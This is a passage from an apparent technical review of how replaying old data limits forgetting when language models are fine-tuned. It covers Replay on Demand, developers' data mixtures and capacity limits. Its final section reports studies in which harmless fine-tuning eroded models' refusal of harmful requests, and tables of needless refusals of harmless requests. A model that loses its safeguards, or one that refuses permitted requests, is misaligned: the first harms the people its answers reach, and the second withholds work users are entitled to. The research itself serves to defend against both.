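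In a larger test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical web text until its loss on held-out mathematics began to rise. They used a strong replay weight (λ = 10) and a low learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot the earlier text. It forgot least with the divergence penalty, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated, and next-token replay was only slightly worse.

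They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The model learned less mathematics and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, so restricting the weight changes in this way did not protect old knowledge. Each result comes from a single run, and the new data had only one token for every 3,000 in pretraining.

### Verilog and the wrong kind of old text

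Replay is harder to set up for models already trained to follow instructions. These models learn to write answers but not the users' questions, so it is unclear how to sample a fair range of their abilities. Marek and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, still produces text like its pretraining data when given only the marker that opens a document. Its first three samples began as a report of a medical trial, an essay on the origins of Cinderella and a Python program.

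One study fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Because Meta has not released Llama 3's pretraining data, the study compared replaying text the model had generated with replaying the published pretraining data of another model, Olmo 3.

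Replaying either kind of text with the divergence penalty almost eliminated forgetting. Next-token training on the Olmo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the Olmo text was also new to the model, so it had to learn a second unfamiliar distribution as well as Verilog.

The coin model shows how this can happen. If the old model gives heads a probability of 2/3 and 90% of the substitute flips are heads, next-token training pulls the prediction towards 0.9 before any new task begins. The divergence penalty uses the old prediction as its target, so it pulls towards 2/3 regardless of the share of heads in the substitute flips. Khan and Swaroop relied on the same property when they replaced old labels with the old model's predictions.

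### What the weights already contained

Text that a model generates before fine-tuning can contain only information stored in its weights at that point. If replaying this text prevents forgetting as well as replaying real old text does, those weights already held the information needed to preserve the model's old predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning destroys that information because nothing in its updates preserves it.

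This is evidence against the view that replay generally works by supplying missing information, at least for these models when fine-tuning starts. It supports the explanation that replay restores the old gradient. Ordinary fine-tuning also satisfies the update condition, so the condition does not explain the difference. The learner needs a larger state during fine-tuning because it must keep the frozen weights, or samples from them, while its current weights change. The result also does not prove that the old weights were a sufficient state, because a sufficient state must support all later learning as well as the old predictions.

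The method fails for the two-weight network from the introduction. After learning task A, the network has weights (1, 1), but these do not record that A's input was (1, 1). Replaying the network's own answers to random inputs would train it to keep those weights, which give the wrong answer to task B. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, this is the same penalty on weight changes that left elastic weight consolidation with errors on both tasks. Language models avoid much of this problem because they predict whole texts, so their weights also record what kinds of input to expect.

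Training on model output can also ruin a model if the output comes from the current model instead of a frozen copy. Suppose new training has moved the coin model from 2/3 to 1/2. Flips from the frozen copy pull it back toward 2/3 on average. Flips from the current model produce an average gradient of zero whatever the model's current value, so they don't correct the change. With continued training on its own flips, the model drifts randomly, as the running-average learner does.

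A similar loss occurs when each new model learns only from the output of the one before. Suppose a word makes up one token in 1,000, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 tokens. There is a 37% chance that the sample does not contain the word. If it does not, a model that matched the sample exactly would never use the word, and neither would its successors. Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse. Real networks do not match their samples exactly, and large samples slow the loss, but rare material still disappears first.

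Marek and colleagues avoid most of this because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and the reference model stays fixed. But when a model learns several tasks in turn, each frozen copy is missing whatever the model lost in the previous round. They saw no such loss in their four-task example, but most of their experiments had only one new task.

### When the model has no room left

Even good replay data cannot prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model with 6 million parameters would then hold at most about 3 megabytes, however much text it was trained on.

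They pretrained models of this size on English, some on 20 tokens per parameter and others on 17,000 (100 billion tokens in total), then fine-tuned them on Spanish with the divergence penalty. The lightly trained models improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained models got worse at English as they learned Spanish, and changing the replay weight λ only traded one language against the other. With a strong penalty, they failed to reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes over the data. The likely cause is a lack of spare capacity, although the result resembles the loss of plasticity in image classifiers.

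The same limit appears when the small model trains on English and Spanish together until it stops improving. Changing the proportions of the two languages improves one and worsens the other, and no mixture gives a low loss on both. Joint training has this limit whenever no weights are acceptable for every task. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less, but adding replay helped much more than increasing the size.

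The evidence for this limit is indirect, because Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss and did not measure how much information the weights held. Most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer. The limit may still matter in practice, because some developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

The learning rate also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models to the same loss on English and then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. A low learning rate during fine-tuning reduced forgetting, and so did a high one during pretraining. But once the fine-tuning rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. They also tested replay by putting old and new sequences in the same batch and using the next-token loss on both.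 This let the model use a high rate and finish much sooner without the forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes.

### How much old data developers use

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe very different mixtures. About half of OLMo 2's midtraining data came from its original pretraining set. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the successor model's midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens, of which 22.5% are high-quality pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Much of the rest is synthetic mathematics, code, questions and reasoning. Because the web pages were chosen for quality, they, unlike a reservoir, are not a representative sample of the old data.

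In continued pretraining on a new language, English usually serves as the old data. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) reports a training mix of about 194 billion tokens, with nine parts Korean to one part English. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), which covers a Hebrew project, used 40% English and describes it as an anchor against forgetting. *BYOL* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little available text, such as Chichewa and Māori, combined equal amounts of text in the new language, English text, and English text translated into the new language.

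These mixtures also serve other purposes, such as making scarce text go further, so they are weak evidence about how much replay a model needs. Kalra and colleagues tested the amount directly. They asked how large a step on the training mixture can be before the loss on some other data starts to rise. If Δ is the direction of the update, g the gradient of the old loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives, a step of size η changes the old loss by about

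−η Δ·g + ½ η² ΔᵀHΔ

The old loss therefore rises once η exceeds 2Δ·g / ΔᵀHΔ. Kalra and colleagues estimate this limit by trying different step sizes, which avoids calculating H.

For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on general web text and mathematics, a mixture with about 70% general text allowed the largest step acceptable for every kind of data. The model was then trained on a billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. School mathematics improved most with little general text and a high learning rate, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell. The best compromise was about 60% general text with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

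Other experiments found that much smaller shares of replayed data help. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) used artificial biographies and found that a replay share of 10% retained a substantial amount of the old knowledge. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixed up to 5% midtraining data into reinforcement learning on mathematics. Every mixture lowered the loss on held-out midtraining data below its starting value, while training in separate stages raised it. Mathematics accuracy fell very slightly as the share grew, and coding accuracy also fell.

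Thede and colleagues' legal experiment helps reconcile these figures. Replay at 10% removed 77% of the rise in general loss, and replay at 50% removed 96%. As with image classifiers, each additional old example helps less, so the right share depends on how much forgetting a developer will accept.

Even a 50% replay share gives the old data far less weight than joint training would. Thede and colleagues calculate that Nemotron's old data would have about 4,000 times the weight of the new data if every token counted equally, as in exact Bayesian updating from a flat prior. A replay share of r gives the old data a relative weight of r/(1 − r), which is 0.25 for 20% replay and 1 for 50%. But the model starts from parameters that already fit the old data, so the gradient from the replayed data only has to keep it near them.

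Replaying old data can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, mixed general text into fine-tuning and removed the same number of steps from pretraining to keep the total fixed. With the best mixture, the model performed as well as it would have with 1.87 times as much new data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Replay can therefore be useful for more than avoiding forgetting, and a gain on the new task does not show how much the model retained.

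In a test closer to continual learning, *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) trained models with 150 to 530 million parameters on five kinds of text in turn. Training on only one kind at a time caused severe forgetting. A method that adjusts the data mixture during training nearly matched full retraining with up to 66% less computation.

### Replay on Demand

A fixed replay share uses the same amount of old data whether or not the model is forgetting. Replay on Demand, a method from Thede and colleagues, instead scores old and new passages and fills each batch with the highest-scoring ones. A new passage's score is how much higher the current model's loss is than that of a specialist model trained only on the new domain, which estimates how much the current model has left to learn. An old passage's score is how much its loss has risen since adaptation began.

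For example, a legal passage scores 0.4 if the model's loss on it is 1.4 and the specialist's is 1.0. An old passage whose loss has risen from 0.9 to 1.1 scores 0.2, and one whose loss has not changed scores zero. At the start, every old passage scores zero, so the model trains almost entirely on new text. As it learns the new domain and begins to forget, it trains on more old passages. Their share reached 19–32% towards the end of training.

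Thede and colleagues compared this with fixed shares of replay and with model merging, which averages the weights of the original model and the specialist. Within each setting, all the trained runs in the table used the same number of training tokens. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Method | Old data in training | Loss on new domain | Rise in general loss | Test accuracy lost (points) |
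|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal text, Nemotron 12B** | | | | |
| No replay | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Fixed share | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Fixed share | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Fixed share | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Merging, 60% specialist | – | 1.013 | 0.256 | 3.0 |
| Replay on Demand | 21% | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| **German text, Qwen3.5 9B** | | | | |
| No replay | 0% | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
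| Fixed share | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| Fixed share | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Merging, 80% specialist | – | 1.809 | 0.292 | 5.1 |
| Replay on Demand | 16% | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

Thede and colleagues emphasise that, on legal text, general loss rose 43% less with their method than with a fixed 10% share of old data. But their method ended up using 21% old data, and the loss rose only 13% less than with a fixed 20% share. The method's clearest advantage is that it found a good share in one run, without a search over fixed shares. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

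The method also chose which old data to replay. When Nemotron adapted to German, the method replayed the kinds of text the model would otherwise have forgotten most at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data. In a separate test with the same average share of replay, choosing the best passages from old and new data together worked better than choosing them within fixed quotas, so the timing of replay mattered as well as its content.

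Loss on old text and performance on old tasks can rank methods differently. In the German experiment, merging raised the general loss about ten times as much as Replay on Demand did, but the merged model lost less accuracy on the tests. Merging also needs no further training once the specialist model exists, though the merged model learned slightly less German.

### Proxy data

The Qwen results are weaker because Thede and colleagues did not have Qwen's pretraining data and used Nemotron's as a proxy. Replay on Demand lost 6.1 points of test accuracy, compared with 5.2 for fixed replay with almost the same share of old data, although its general loss was lower. On a smaller Qwen model, it lost 10.7 points, compared with 9.0 for the closest fixed share. Much of the remaining loss was in reasoning.

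Thede and colleagues trace this to the score for old passages. A model that has fully learned its pretraining data has a gradient near zero on that data, so a rise in loss there indicates forgetting. The Qwen models had not fully learned the proxy text. Their loss on it was 1.02 to 1.08 before adaptation, compared with 0.81 to 0.90 for Nemotron. Training on this text could therefore lower their loss by teaching them something new, which would hide any forgetting of older abilities.

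Marek and colleagues met a similar problem when next-token training on Olmo's data increased forgetting in Llama. Thede and colleagues suggest the same remedy, scoring passages by how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. They did not test it because it would require storing or recomputing the original model's probabilities for every token, while the current method stores a single loss for each passage.

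Replay on Demand also needs a specialist model and must compute the loss on two candidate passages for each one it trains on. A smaller model can do much of this work. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model selected and trained a 35-billion-parameter one on them in the same order. The larger model's results were about as good as with a fixed replay share of 32%.

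### Keeping safe behaviour

Fine-tuning can undo a language model's training to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on safety examples and then on 5,000 school mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests.

They compared several ways to prevent this. Replaying 250 safety examples, with a penalty for departing from the safe model's outputs on them, cut the figure to 0.5%, while the share of mathematics problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22%. The figure was 0.9% with A-GEM, which uses stored examples only to block conflicting updates, 16.0% with model merging, and 44.8% with elastic weight consolidation.

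Learning without Forgetting, which stores no old examples and penalises changes in how the model represents the new inputs, reached 2.7%. But when 20% of the user's training data was harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 55.6% of requests, compared with 3.5% under replay. Replay therefore worked best here partly because it kept showing the model the requests it should refuse.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested two parts of this kind of replay separately. Their models learned code, German summarisation and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. The replay buffer held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. One method trained the model on the supplied answers, and another trained it to match the original model's scores for each possible next token.

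The table gives the percentage of harmful requests to which the model gave a harmful answer and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused. The figures are averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral 7B: harmful answers | Mistral 7B: needless refusals | Llama 3 8B: harmful answers | Llama 3 8B: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
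| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay with supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Replay with original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both kinds of replay | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replaying the original scores kept each model's behavior close to what it was before fine-tuning, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Self-generated replay should have the same limitation, since it also preserves the old model's behavior. The supplied answers taught Mistral to refuse requests that it had often answered before fine-tuning, so the improvement from 52.1% to 1.0% came from learning something new rather than recovering a lost ability.

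The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the order of the tasks. Without replay, harmful answers from Llama rose from 5.8% to 10.4% after it learned science questions first, but averaged 47.7% when it learned them last. Neither model returned to its original level in any of the six orders. With both kinds of replay, harmful answers ended below that level in every order, and scores on the new tasks were about the same as without replay. However, Mistral had begun to refuse most of the harmless requests, which those scores did not reflect.

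Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how replay changed a direction in the models' internal activations that earlier work had closely linked to refusing. In Mistral, replaying the original scores left this direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.976), while replaying the supplied answers changed it much more (0.718). Yet the model that replayed the supplied answers gave far fewer harmful responses. Preserving the direction therefore did not ensure safe behaviour, just as limiting changes to the weights with LoRA did not prevent forgetting.

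The contents of the buffer affected the balance between harmful answers and needless refusals. In two of the task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested both kinds of replay on Mistral with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in the buffer. Its refusal rate on harmless requests was 11 to 15 points lower than with the original buffer, and its rate of harmful answers was 1 to 6 points higher.
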